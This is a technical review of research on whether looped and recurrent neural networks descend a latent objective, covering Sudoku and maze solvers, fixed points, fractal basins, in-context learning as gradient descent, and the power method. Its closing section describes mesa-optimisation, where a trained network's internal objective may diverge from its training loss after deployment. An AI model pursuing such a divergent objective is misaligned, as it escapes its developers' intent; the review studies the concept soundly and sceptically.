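
Zhao and Tang use an energy to choose among answers, without descending it. Their Energy-guided Recursive Model collects 128 answers from a trained Equilibrium Reasoner, which it leaves unchanged, and selects the one with the lowest energy. They write the energy by hand, in a form related to Hopfield networks. For Sudoku, it is low when every row, column and box is close to a valid arrangement of digits. For mazes, it also penalises broken paths, loops and excess length.

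| Selection rule | Sudoku (%) | Pencil puzzles (%) | Mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89.31 | 68.44 | 89.10 |
| Majority vote | 97.90 | 79.07 | 97.80 |
| Highest confidence | 98.58 | 80.73 | 97.80 |
| Lowest hand-built energy | 98.83 | 88.04 | 99.30 |

The mazes have a single solution each, so these scores are not comparable with those on Maze-Hard. The hand-built energy identified a correct answer whenever the 128 attempts contained one. A program that only checked the rules could do the same on puzzles with one solution, and Zhao and Tang acknowledge that they did not compare the two. The results show that knowing the rules helps, but they give no evidence about gradient descent, because the energy does not affect how the state changes.

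The same energy can also limit the number of passes. In a related version that also used the maze energy during sampling, Zhao and Tang stopped once the energy levelled off, after an average of 7.6 passes instead of 64. Accuracy was 99.6%.

### The step to language models

Energies have been less reliable at choosing between predictions in language. Gladstone and colleagues found that selecting the lowest-energy prediction out of five improved perplexity by 10% to 14% in their longest-trained models. Zhao and Tang ran a similar test with eight candidates on a 45-million-parameter Energy-Based Transformer, and perplexity fell by only 0.02%, compared with 0.09% from averaging the candidates. One possible reason is that they summed the energies over many tokens and chose one candidate for the whole stretch, whereas Gladstone and colleagues chose one for each token.

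*OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to descent on a hidden state in a general language model, using models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters. At each position in a text, the model updates a random vector with one gradient step on a learned energy, and the same Transformer then predicts the next token from the text and the updated vector. These models predicted text better than ordinary Transformers trained on the same number of tokens, but that comparison does not account for the computation the energy step adds. Because the models take only one step, the results also cannot show whether repeated descent on the same energy helps, as it does in Sudoku.

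Chen and colleagues tested only small models on structured puzzles and leave open whether their method would work in larger models or on more general reasoning. Scaling it up would mean computing second derivatives through a much larger network, and they already needed custom GPU code to compute them efficiently at 1.8 to 7 million parameters.

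## Observations of how hidden states move in trained networks

Energy-Based Reasoners are designed to descend an energy function. Most looped networks have no explicit energy function, so any latent objective would have to emerge from training. Researchers have looked for signs of such an objective by recording the hidden state and the decoded answer after every pass.

### Plateaus and sudden solutions

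The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in 2025, solves puzzles by looping through two Transformer modules, one of which updates more often than the other. It starts every puzzle from the same hidden state, makes up to 16 passes, and solves 55% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, measured the loss of its decoded answer after each pass. Averaged over the test puzzles, the loss falls smoothly, which looks like gradual refinement. On a single puzzle, the loss quickly drops to a fairly low level and stays there for many passes, then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it.

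The average is smooth because different puzzles make the jump at different times. If each pass solves 10% of the remaining puzzles and leaves the rest unchanged, the unsolved share is 90% after one pass, 81% after two and 35% after ten. This share follows the same curve as the remaining gap in a running average with a = 0.1, although no answer improves gradually in this example.

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar jumps in the Tiny Recursive Model. Two trained versions were run on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 87.5% with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% without it. In the attention version, the puzzles solved after step 16 had a median solving step of 62, and the middle half were solved between steps 33 and 130. If the chance of solving a puzzle were the same at every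 step, with the same median, the middle half would fall between about steps 35 and 108. The observed times are close to this pattern but have a longer tail.

The hidden state also moves abruptly. In these late solutions, the high-level part of the state typically changed by 24% of its length in the step before the solution and by 88% in the solving step. Its movement then fell more than tenfold. On puzzles the model never solved, the state was still moving strongly at step 512.

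Gradient descent can produce a plateau followed by a sudden drop. For example, the loss ¼(1 − h²)² is flat at h = 0 and has minima at 1 and −1. Starting from h = 0.001 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent lowers the loss only from 0.250 to 0.243 in the first 50 steps, then to 0.006 in the next 30. During this plateau h hardly moves, because the gradient is small. In the Tiny Recursive Model, by contrast, the low-level part of the state was typically changing by 76% of its length per step at step 16, on puzzles that the model would solve later. If those updates are gradient steps, they must be long and keep overshooting.

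### Wrong fixed points and a hand-made error measure

Ren and Liu plotted HRM's hidden states along the two directions in which they varied most, and found four kinds of trajectory:

- In a "trivial success", the state reaches the correct answer within the first few passes and stays there.
- In a "non-trivial success", it lingers near one point for many passes, then leaps away and solves the puzzle.
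- In a "trivial failure", it wanders or oscillates without finding the answer.
- In a "non-trivial failure", it settles on a fixed point that gives a wrong answer.

HRM's designers assumed that the state would stop changing once it gave the correct answer. On the hard test puzzles, later passes do not change a correct answer. But when Ren and Liu tried very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell missing, HRM held the correct answer only about 75% of the time. On some puzzles with a single missing cell, it never found the answer. If HRM has a latent objective, its minima are in the wrong place for some of the easiest inputs. Ren and Liu attribute these failures to the training, which used only very hard puzzles and backpropagated through only one pass. Adding copies of the training puzzles with some of the missing digits filled in removed them.

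To study the wrong fixed points, Ren and Liu defined an error measure that does not require the solution. It is the total number of times digits repeat within each row, column and box of the decoded grid. They computed this error for hidden states around one correct fixed point and one misleading fixed point. On the plane they plotted, the misleading point was a shallow local minimum. Along the straight line from there to the correct point, the error rose slightly before dropping to zero. They call this rise an "energy barrier".

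Swapping a 5 and a 7 in the same row and box of a solved Sudoku grid can create such a barrier. The row and box still contain each digit once, but two columns now have a repeated digit, so there are two conflicts. Correcting one of the two cells raises the count to three, because the row, the box and one column then each contain a repeated digit. Correcting the other cell as well brings the count to zero. A method that changes one cell at a time and never accepts more conflicts would stay at the swapped grid.

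Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may be implicitly minimising something like this conflict count, but warn that it is premature to say the model runs an optimisation algorithm on the count. The count ignores the puzzle's given digits, so any valid grid scores zero, even one that contradicts them. A barrier along one straight line also does not show that every path has one, because the hidden state has many more dimensions than the plot.

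The leaps are harder to explain as gradient steps on this measure. HRM has no random noise, so a state that leaves a misleading point after several passes was never at a stable fixed point. If the conflict count has a local minimum there, its negative gradient nearby points back towards that minimum. A large update could still jump over the barrier and reduce conflicts in a single pass, but it would not follow the negative gradient.

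The interventions that raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9% mostly gave HRM more attempts. Ren and Liu ran ten saved versions of the network from the second half of training. They also created nine versions of each puzzle by swapping digits, for example 3s and 8s. In both cases they took a majority vote among the runs that had halted. The table gives accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Training puzzles | Single run (%) | Vote over saved networks (%) | Vote over relabelled puzzles (%) | Both (%) |
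|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 55.0 | 64.2 | 73.2 | 85.4 |
| Hard and easier | 59.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 | 96.9 |

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. The gains from voting also fit the gradient reading, because restarting an optimiser from different points is a common remedy for local minima. But they aren't evidence for one account over the other, because voting helps any solver that makes different mistakes on different runs. On mazes, the same votes raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%. Wrong fixed points were rare there, and most failures came from states that did not stay at the answer.

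### Fractal basins

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied how a loop's starting state affects the time it takes to settle. They kept the network and the puzzle fixed and varied the starting state over a two-dimensional slice of the state space, typically using a grid of 200 by 200 points. For each point they counted the passes until the decoded answer stopped changing. The main experiments used four combinations of model and task:

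| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium Reasoners | Sudoku |
| Fixed-Point Reasoners | mazes |
| Tiny Recursive Model | visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 |
| Parcae, fine-tuned | Countdown, an arithmetic game |

On easy puzzles, nearby starting states take similar times to settle. On hard puzzles, a tiny change in the starting state can lengthen the settling time by orders of magnitude, and a map of settling times across starting states looks like a fractal, with more detail appearing at higher magnification.

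These "basins" are regions with similar settling times, and nearly all the starting states in a map lead to the same answer. Lai and colleagues excluded slices in which fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the model's final answer, or in which more than 1% reached the limit on passes. Their statistics therefore provide little evidence about wrong fixed points like HRM's, where a run can stay indefinitely.

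The slow runs pass close to saddle points, which are fixed points that attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Near a saddle point, the decoded answer is almost correct. For example, a Sudoku grid may have a few repeated digits, or a maze path may run into a dead end. Two runs that start close together can leave the saddle point in different directions and take very different routes to the solution.

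Lai and colleagues also trained a small looped Transformer from scratch to see how these saddle points form. Each problem had eight linear equations in eight unknowns, with arithmetic modulo 3, so there were 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the network had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and the state settled smoothly on a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points turned into saddle points. Accuracy rose abruptly, and fractal basins appeared at the same time. Small disturbances then grew temporarily in the unknowns that required several steps of elimination, but not in those that direct substitution could solve.

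A loop that descends a latent objective could develop this way if training turned the wrong minima into saddle points. Lai and colleagues counted the unstable directions using the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. However, this count does not distinguish real eigenvalues from complex ones, and only real ones would fit a preconditioned gradient.

The fractal basins do not rule out gradient steps, because a loop takes finite steps, which can produce more complicated basins than following the gradient exactly. *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal* (2024) traced true steepest descent on the energy of simulated packings of soft spheres and found that the basins were not fractal. Two widely used fast optimisers, FIRE and L-BFGS, broke the same basins into scattered fragments because they take finite steps. Gradient descent with an adaptive step size kept the basins fairly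 smooth but assigned large regions to the wrong minimum. Large steps can make even plain gradient descent chaotic. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves this for one family of losses, in which the region where the method converges has a fractal boundary.

The kind of fractal helps show whether the updates could be lowering an objective at every step. In some of the models, Lai and colleagues found "slim fractals", whose structure thins out at higher magnification until the boundary is smooth. A double pendulum with friction also produces slim fractals, even though its energy keeps falling until it comes to rest, so this kind of basin is compatible with a falling objective. In other models, the structure appeared equally complex at every scale. Such fractals usually come from a permanent chaotic set of states, which normally contains cycles, and no function can fall at every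 step of a cycle. That would rule out an objective that falls from every starting state, but the updates could still be gradient steps that are too long to lower the objective every time.

### Rotation near fixed points

In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) examined the eigenvalues directly. Kim trained fifteen looped networks, each with a hidden state of only 16 numbers, to report whether an input signal was positive or negative. In some trials the signal disappeared partway through, so the network had to remember its decision. The networks differed in how often the signal disappeared and in their random initial weights. All fifteen scored 100% on new trials.

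Kim then looked at the fixed point for one decision while gradually strengthening the evidence for the other. The networks with perfect scores responded in three ways. In some, the fixed point merged with a saddle point and both disappeared, which Kim calls the fold phase. In others, a pair of complex eigenvalues crossed the unit circle (a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation), so the fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state kept moving around it. In a third group, the fixed point for the wrong decision stayed stable throughout the tested range. The outcome depended mainly on the initial weights. When Kim trained ten networks with the signal disappearing in half of the trials, five were in the fold phase, one had a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, one kept its stable fixed point, and three had only one stable decision to begin with.

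In the network that Kim studied in most detail, the complex eigenvalues at the crossing were 0.9886 ± 0.1504i. Their absolute value is 1, and they rotate the state by 0.151 radians per pass, or one full turn every 42 passes. The corresponding eigenvalues of the residual update, −0.0114 ± 0.1504i, are also complex, so by the eigenvalue test the update is neither a plain nor a preconditioned gradient near this fixed point.

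Momentum can produce complex eigenvalues, but it explains this network only before the crossing. A rotation that multiplies the state's length by r corresponds to a momentum coefficient of r². At the crossing the coefficient is 1, so the influence of past gradients never fades. With stronger evidence the coefficient exceeds 1, so their influence grows with time, which does not happen in a normal optimiser. If the state keeps circling after the crossing, as Kim's simulations suggest, no function of the full state, including any stored momentum, can decrease at every pass.

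The fold phase allows the gradient reading but provides little evidence for it. Near the fold, Kim describes the whole network with an update for a single number u:

u ← u + gε + bu²

Here ε is how far the evidence is past the fold, and g and b come from the trained network's derivatives. This formula predicted settling times to within a few percent. But every smooth update of a single number is a gradient step on some function, so the success of this one-dimensional formula doesn't show that the full state follows a gradient. Some of the fold networks also had complex leading eigenvalues when there was no evidence for either decision, so they also fail the test there.

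These are toy networks, and the complex pair in the detailed example belongs to the fixed point for the wrong decision. Still, they show that neither the task nor perfect accuracy determines whether a network's updates can be read as gradient-descent steps.

In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found rotation in a larger trained loop. Near correct solutions, the slowest-fading movement in HRM was a spiral with complex eigenvalues, so a preconditioned gradient cannot describe HRM there. In Fixed-Point Reasoners, the slowest-fading movement alternated between two sides of the solution and had a real, negative eigenvalue. A delta-rule step with b between 1 and 2 also has such an eigenvalue, so this model could be taking gradient steps that overshoot.

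To test whether these movements delayed settling, Park and Rusch removed the oscillating component once, near the solution, and then let the network continue normally. The state settled sooner, and the time saved closely matched the prediction from the Jacobian. In Fixed-Point Reasoners, removing it left the answer unchanged. But performance got worse when they kept suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised, and they infer from this that the oscillation can help the model reason. The suppression may also have pushed the state into regions it never visited in training, so the drop in performance does not establish what the oscillation does.

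The measurements by Krishna and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with plain gradient descent. At step 512, after the attention version had solved a puzzle, a small disturbance in the most sensitive direction typically grew about 27-fold in one step, but the model absorbed such disturbances within 16 steps. A disturbance along the state's direction of travel shrank to about a quarter or a third of its size. A plain gradient update has a symmetric Jacobian, so near a fixed point the most sensitive direction would map back to itself and the disturbance would grow 27-fold again at the next step.

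A stable preconditioned gradient update could produce temporary 27-fold growth, but only if the preconditioner scaled some directions at least 27² = 729 times as much as others. This bound follows because the update's Jacobian becomes symmetric when the coordinates are rescaled by the square root of the preconditioner. A researcher would need an independent reason to expect such an extreme preconditioner.

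### Orbits and drift in looped language models

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, ran it for 128 passes and tracked each token's hidden state. Many states settled on a fixed point. Some moved in orbits, including the state for the number 3 in a maths question, and others drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the orbits may help with arithmetic and that the model may use the drift to count passes, but they did not test either idea.

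Tokens whose hidden states fail to reach a fixed point are rare. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) classified every token in a set of maths problems. Without a system prompt, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. With the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots, 0.14% failed, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. In a Llama model converted to run in a loop, almost every token reached a fixed point.

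The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by inspecting the trajectories. They counted a token as settled if at least 90% of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the final state, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. A state in a small permanent orbit could pass this test, and so could one that spirals in to a fixed point. The low percentages therefore show that large lasting orbits are rare, but not that the eigenvalues are real.

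Blayney and colleagues compared four looped language models on 256 of the maths problems. Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae approached fixed points, while the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro kept drifting through 128 passes. Ouro was the only one that did not feed the input back into the loop on every pass. In untrained networks, leaving out this input made every tested design unstable, so Ouro's drift may come from its architecture rather than from the computation it learned.

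The observed motion also depends on where in the loop a researcher records the state. When a loop contains several layers, each layer's output can approach a different fixed point. Recording the state after every layer then shows a repeating cycle, even though the state after each complete pass has stopped changing. This cycle is compatible with reading the complete pass as a descent step on a latent objective.

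Orbits can also appear before any training. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) ran small loops with random weights. Each pass kept 90% of the old state and added the output of a Transformer block. After 20,000 passes, 17% to 20% of the networks had not settled at most widths, and 29% had not settled at the largest width, 256. An orbit in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that the network learned it for a purpose.

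Buehlmaier also trained a loop to copy a symbol across several positions in eight passes. After training, the loop converged to a stable fixed point, but it gave the correct answer only for a few passes before getting there. On the longest gap, accuracy was 100% after eight passes, 89% after nine, 42% after ten, and at chance from the twelfth pass onwards. Training with a varying number of passes widened this window, but accuracy still dropped when the number of passes was outside the range used in training. These networks had hidden states of only 32 numbers per token, so the result may not hold for large language models.

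### From a falling loss to a latent objective

A smooth average loss, a falling decoded loss and a latent objective are three different findings. HRM's loss is smooth on average but does not improve steadily on individual puzzles. Even if the decoded loss fell on every pass of every run, it would not be a plausible latent objective, because calculating it requires the correct answer, which, as Ren and Liu point out, the model does not have. The model could follow the gradient of this loss only if it had already solved the puzzle.

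A latent objective can also fall while the answers get worse, as in Johansson's experiment with logical formulas. The same happens in Buehlmaier's copying task, where some function of the state falls as the loop converges and loses the answer.

Ren and Liu's conflict count is a reasonable starting point for a direct test of the gradient reading in HRM because it does not use the solution. Researchers could make it differentiable by calculating the expected number of conflicts from the model's digit probabilities, and add a penalty for changing the given digits. They could then compare the gradient of this function with HRM's updates, especially in the passes just before a sudden solution. If the update there points across the barrier while the negative gradient points back towards the misleading fixed point, HRM is not descending this function, even if the number of conflicts falls on every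 pass.

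## Attempts to identify the algorithm a trained recurrence runs

A researcher can name one algorithm and test whether a trained network runs it, instead of searching for an unknown objective. Matching answers are weak evidence, because different algorithms often give the same answer. Stronger tests compare the network's intermediate states with the algorithm's, or alter a state midway and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers also test the network on inputs unlike the training data, where competing algorithms should make different mistakes.

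### Gradient descent on examples in the input

A model learns in context if it uses examples in its input to perform a new task while its weights stay fixed. In the standard experiment, each sequence has its own random matrix W. The sequence contains pairs of an input x and a target y = Wx, and ends with an input that has no target. The network has to infer W from the pairs.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained one layer of linear attention on this task, with ten examples per sequence. Such a layer can take one gradient step from zero on the squared error, as in the earlier derivation, with the inputs as keys and the targets as values. The trained layer's predictions were nearly identical to those of a gradient step with the best step size. Averaging its weights with weights derived by hand, after a correction for scale,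 left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together, because the step size suited only the training range.

A single linear attention layer can do little more than add up products of keys and values, so this match doesn't show that the layer corrects errors. Applying the layer repeatedly tests whether it does. In the hand-derived version, each pass subtracts the latest change in the prediction from every target, so the next pass works on the remaining errors. The trained layer was trained to make only one pass, but with a slightly shorter step, its loss followed the same curve as gradient descent over many passes.

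The objective in this case is a function of W, which is not stored in the hidden state. Suppose there is one example, with x = 1 and y = 2, the final input is 3, and the step size is 0.5. The state holds the remaining error r and the prediction p. Over two passes, r goes from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and p goes from 0 to 3 to 4.5, as they would if W had moved from 0 to 1 to 1.5. Because r affects p but p does not affect r, the update fails the symmetry test. It is still a preconditioned gradient step, since its matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors.

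A loop that von Oswald and colleagues trained to make two passes outperformed two steps of plain gradient descent and matched a variant they call GD++. On each pass, GD++ also multiplies every input by H = I − γXXᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs and γ is a single tuned number. Multiplying the inputs by H has the same effect as multiplying the gradient by H², so the second pass is a preconditioned step. For example, if XXᵀ has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and γ is 0.2, the relative curvatures in those two directions become 0.48 and 0.64, so one step size suits both.

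von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved to next-token prediction. Each sequence came from a dynamical system with its own random matrix, and the proposed inner loss was

L(Φ) = Σ ½‖sⱼ₊₁ − Φsⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the observations sⱼ so far. The prediction errors of Transformers with three and seven attention layers fell with sequence length almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of a theoretical algorithm did. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing.

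Most steps of this algorithm leave Φ unchanged and approximate (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹s, where S contains the past observations, s is the latest one and λ sets a penalty on the size of Φ. A single gradient step on the regression loss then completes the calculation. Linear readouts could recover (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹s more accurately from deeper layers, as expected if the model runs this algorithm. But a readout shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

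### Faster methods and pretrained language models

Fu, Chen and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) that Transformers improve too quickly from layer to layer to be running plain gradient descent. They proposed an iterative form of Newton's method instead. This method squares the relative error at each step, so an error of 1/2 falls to 1/256 in three steps, whereas halving it each time takes seven. Each middle layer of their Transformers made about as much progress as three Newton steps, and gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match that progress. LSTMs behaved more like gradient descent with one step per example.

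These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Newton iteration approximates the inverse of XXᵀ, and multiplying the gradient at W = 0 by that approximation is a preconditioned gradient step. Both groups describe the network as minimising the same squared error, but they disagree about how fast the preconditioner improves. The preconditioner is computed from the input data by a rule stated in advance, so the claim remains testable.

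The result is harder to extend to language models. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) points out that the early experiments trained networks explicitly to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire this ability from ordinary text. The paper compared giving LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, examples in its input with fine-tuning it on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods differed in their sensitivity to the order of the examples and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. This is good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to fine-tuning the model. It doesn't rule out gradient steps on some small model inside the activations, as von Oswald and colleagues proposed, but nobody has identified such a model in LLaMA-7B.

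### Regression and filtering in a recurrent state

Reordering the examples is also a useful test for recurrent memories, because it can change the delta rule's result but not linear attention's sum Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. In the earlier two-key example, storing the value 2 first gave S = (0.82, −0.24), and reversing the order gives S = (1, 0).

Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, used the version that ignores order. Their network is a linear recurrent network, in the same family as state-space models such as Mamba. It reads three tokens at a time, adds yxᵀ to its state and multiplies the state by the next input to make a prediction. This gives the same output as one gradient step, starting from zero, on all the examples so far. Networks trained on synthetic regression tasks matched the predicted behaviour and parameters. But Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they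 built the gradient step into the architecture, so the result shows that a network with this design can learn to use it, not that other state-space models learn to do the same.

A 2026 paper offers a different account of state-space models. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, argue that these models learn Bayesian filtering, in which the hidden state is a running estimate of an unobserved quantity. In their tasks, a hidden vector changes linearly from step to step and the network sees noisy measurements of it. The best estimator for a known system of this kind is the Kalman filter:

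h ← Ah + K(x − CAh)

A describes how the hidden vector changes, C how it produces measurements, and K how far to trust a new one.

Zhang and Xing prove that a trained selective state-space model approaches the best possible predictor as the number of training tasks and the length of the input grow. The proof assumes that the network is expressive enough and that training reaches a global optimum. Under squared error, the best predictor is by definition the Bayesian average over all possibilities, so any architecture able to compute it would reach it under those assumptions. We therefore learn little from the theorem about what is special to state-space models or which calculation produces the prediction.

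They also prove that filtering beats "gradient descent" when successive measurement errors are correlated. But their version of gradient descent assumes independent errors and essentially averages past observations. The Transformers that von Oswald and colleagues studied instead fitted a rule that maps each observation to the next.

The filter's correction K(x − CAh) is also a preconditioned gradient step on the squared measurement error, weighted by the noise. With A = C = 1 and a constant K = a, the filter is the running average h ← h + a(x − h). Multiplying by A can break the gradient form, for example when A rotates the state.

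### The power method

*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) has the strongest theoretical result about what a trained loop computes. The task is to find the leading principal component of a set of vectors, which is the unit vector a that maximizes aᵀXXᵀa, where the columns of X are the vectors in the set. The power method finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by XXᵀ and rescaling the result to length 1.

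Their loop has linear attention and rescales its state after every pass. Training rewards only a final answer close to the right direction, with no target for intermediate passes. Wu and colleagues proved that training keeps the update in the form

a ← (I + ρXXᵀ)a, rescaled to length 1

and that ρ grows without limit. As ρ grows, the old state contributes less and less, and in the limit each pass is exactly one step of the power method. The proof requires data whose distribution looks the same after any rotation, and particular starting weights. These conditions leave ρ as the only thing that matters for the result, so training selects a step size rather than choosing freely among algorithms. Without the rescaling, even training on power-method steps leaves ρ at a finite value, and the loop converges more slowly.

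Each pass of the learned algorithm is also exactly a gradient step of size ρ on the function −½aᵀXXᵀa, whose gradient is −XXᵀa, followed by rescaling. In an Energy-Based Reasoner, rescaling can undo the progress of a step, but here it never does. Suppose XXᵀ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the state starts at (0.6, 0.8) along the corresponding eigenvectors. Two steps of the power method raise aᵀXXᵀa from 1.72 to 2.67 and then to 2.96, close to the maximum of 3. "Power method" and "gradient descent with a very large step on a sphere" describe the same calculation, so evidence for one is evidence for the other.

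### A soft forward search

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) identified an algorithm by measurement. Their networks read statements such as "A is B", each a one-way link in a graph, and decide which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a given starting node. Training problems needed three to six links and test problems seven to twelve.

They trained five versions of a small four-layer Transformer from scratch. Two of them fed the final hidden vector back in as the next input six times before answering. This is close to a loop, but each vector occupies a new position and can attend to earlier ones. One of these two, the "bottleneck" version, had to answer from those six vectors alone. It was the most accurate of the five on the longer problems, slightly ahead of the other feedback version.

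The remaining versions did worse because they relied on clues in the training graphs, where the correct candidate tended to have fewer incoming links. When Cheng and Zhang moved links to reverse this clue without changing the correct answer, accuracy fell sharply in the versions that answered directly or after meaningless pause tokens, but much less in those with recurrent hidden vectors. A version trained to write out its reasoning relied on a similar clue about which link to follow first.

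In the most informative experiment, Cheng and Zhang transplanted hidden states between runs of the network on two versions of a problem. They made the second version by swapping the destinations of two links at a chosen depth, so that the other candidate became reachable. They then copied the state at one step from the altered run into the original run and let the original run continue. If the network searches outwards from the starting node, the two runs should have similar states until the search reaches the altered link, so a transplant before that point should have no effect. After that point, the copied state should already be on the other path and lead to the other answer.

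The bottleneck version behaved this way. Changes near the starting node could redirect the answer from early steps, while deeper changes could redirect it only from later steps. For a change at depth four in problems with eight links, the best-timed transplant raised the share of switched answers by 69.9 percentage points. When Cheng and Zhang reduced the recurrent part of the network to 8 of its 20 components, the increase was still 63.9 points. On longer problems, the reduced network agreed with the full one 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for random sets of eight components.

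They call the search "soft" because six steps can cover up to twelve links, and because adding or removing one step barely affects accuracy. The transplants are strong evidence that the hidden state carries the progress of a search, but weaker evidence that it represents every node reached so far. In a graph with two separate paths, information about which path the search is on may be enough to switch the answer.

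Cheng and Zhang do not propose a gradient form, and an exact forward search does not have one. In a graph with a single link from A to B, let a and b mark whether the search is currently at each node. One step changes (a, b) to (0, a). The residual update has only real eigenvalues, so it does not spiral, but it has one independent eigenvector instead of two. A preconditioned gradient always has a full set near a fixed point, so the search fails the test because it lacks an eigenvector rather than because it has complex eigenvalues, as a rotation does. Some functions, such as 2a² + b², still decrease at every step. The trained network only approximates the search, and a slight change to the rule can restore the missing eigenvector, so determining whether the network's update has a gradient form would require examining the network's own Jacobian.

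### Policy improvement in the Tiny Recursive Model

Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, borrow their account from reinforcement learning. A policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, and policy improvement raises the probability of actions that score well. In the Tiny Recursive Model, the "actions" are possible answers. Decoding the state before and after an update gives two sets of probabilities, π and π⁺. They define the score of an answer a as

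A(a) = log π⁺(a) − log π(a)

Multiplying π(a) by the exponential of A(a) then gives π⁺(a), which is the standard form of policy improvement.

But the formula works for any update, good or bad. If the correct answer's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1, its score is negative, and the formula still reproduces the change exactly. The claim that the network improves its policy depends on assuming that π⁺ behaves like a policy conditioned on success. Asadulaev and colleagues derive a condition under which trusting the update slightly more would reduce the error, and researchers can test it using the correct answers. For the full step from π to π⁺, however, the condition for a lower error is that the correct answer becomes more probable.

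Under this interpretation, each step is also a kind of gradient ascent suited to probabilities, because it maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from π. The score comes from the update's own output, so the construction has the same weakness as a frozen target.

Its practical value lies in a training method in which Asadulaev and colleagues gave each step its own target, a copy of the correct answer that was less corrupted at each successive step. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model trained this way scored 40.0% with 18 network passes, compared with 40.4% for the original Tiny Recursive Model with 336. Shortening the original model's recursion without the new targets reduced its score to 27.1%. On Sudoku, the new method learned more slowly and reached about the same final accuracy. These results show that networks can learn stepwise improvement when trained for it, but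 they don't establish whether networks trained the usual way learn it too.

### Mesa-optimisation and goals

Von Oswald and colleagues call their learned regression algorithm a mesa-optimiser. The term comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Mesa-optimisation occurs when training, itself an optimiser, produces a network that is also an optimiser. The network's own objective, the mesa-objective, may agree with the outer loss on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned about a capable system that pursues such an objective after training.

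The regression networks fit part of this definition, because training gave them a procedure that searches for a good Φ. But a linear attention layer computes a step that would reduce the squared error without computing the error itself.

von Oswald and colleagues also observed a harmless mismatch between objectives. Their networks had learned to pair each observation with the next one. When they gave the networks a regression task as a list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, the networks also paired each target with the unrelated input that followed it. Fitting these false pairs made predictions worse at first, before further examples improved them. Training one extra token to separate the examples reduced the problem.

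An objective of this kind is still not a goal about the world, because reducing a regression loss on keys and values changes only the memory, to fit observations that stay fixed. A program that learns to predict the temperature of a room similarly changes its prediction to match the temperature. We can describe a thermostat as reducing the same kind of squared difference, between the temperature and its setting, but it does so by changing the temperature. In the experiments on dynamical systems, the network's outputs could not affect later observations, so no behaviour in those experiments could have revealed a preference about what those observations would be.

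The keys and values are also internal to the network, and their scale and even sign can be arbitrary. A goal about the world would have to concern something outside the network, such as the temperature of the room, and explain which actions the network takes.

Researchers can look for such a goal only in networks whose actions have consequences. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) studies recurrent networks that learned to bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only its voltage. It asks whether the hidden state encodes the value gradient, which is how the lowest achievable future cost changes with the state of the system. This differs from the gradient reading, which concerns how the hidden state changes.

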